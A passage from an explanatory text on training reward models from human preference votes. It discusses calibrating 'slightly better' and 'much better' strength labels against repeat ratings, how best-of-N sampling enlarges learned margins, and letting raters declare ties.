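which is lowest when p = q. A team can estimate q by collecting second votes on some of the pairs. If a second rater prefers the same output 60% of the time after a "slightly better" vote and 90% of the time after a "much better" vote, those are the targets. They correspond to margins of 0.4 and 2.2. The "slightly better" votes can then stay in the training data with less influence, whereas a filter would throw them away.

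Strength labels also add information about far pairs. A single vote hardly distinguishes a margin of 3 from a margin of 6, but a rater may give the two different strength labels.

Without strength labels, the size of a learned margin partly depends on how the team built the pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses training data made by sampling N outputs and marking the best one as preferred. The learned margins grow linearly with N, and fastest between outputs that have many others between them in quality. A team that samples 16 outputs instead of 4 will therefore get larger margins from raters with the same preferences.

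*When Labelers Stay Silent* reports that pairs with no distinguishable difference are common even in standard datasets, and that forcing a choice on them adds harmful noise to the training data. Its method lets the labeller call a tie, sorts ties into "both good" and "both bad", and uses them in training. Models trained this way on labels from small models outperformed models trained on forced choices by larger models or human experts. A team that collects human votes can easily add a tie button, which keeps close pairs in the data without making raters guess.
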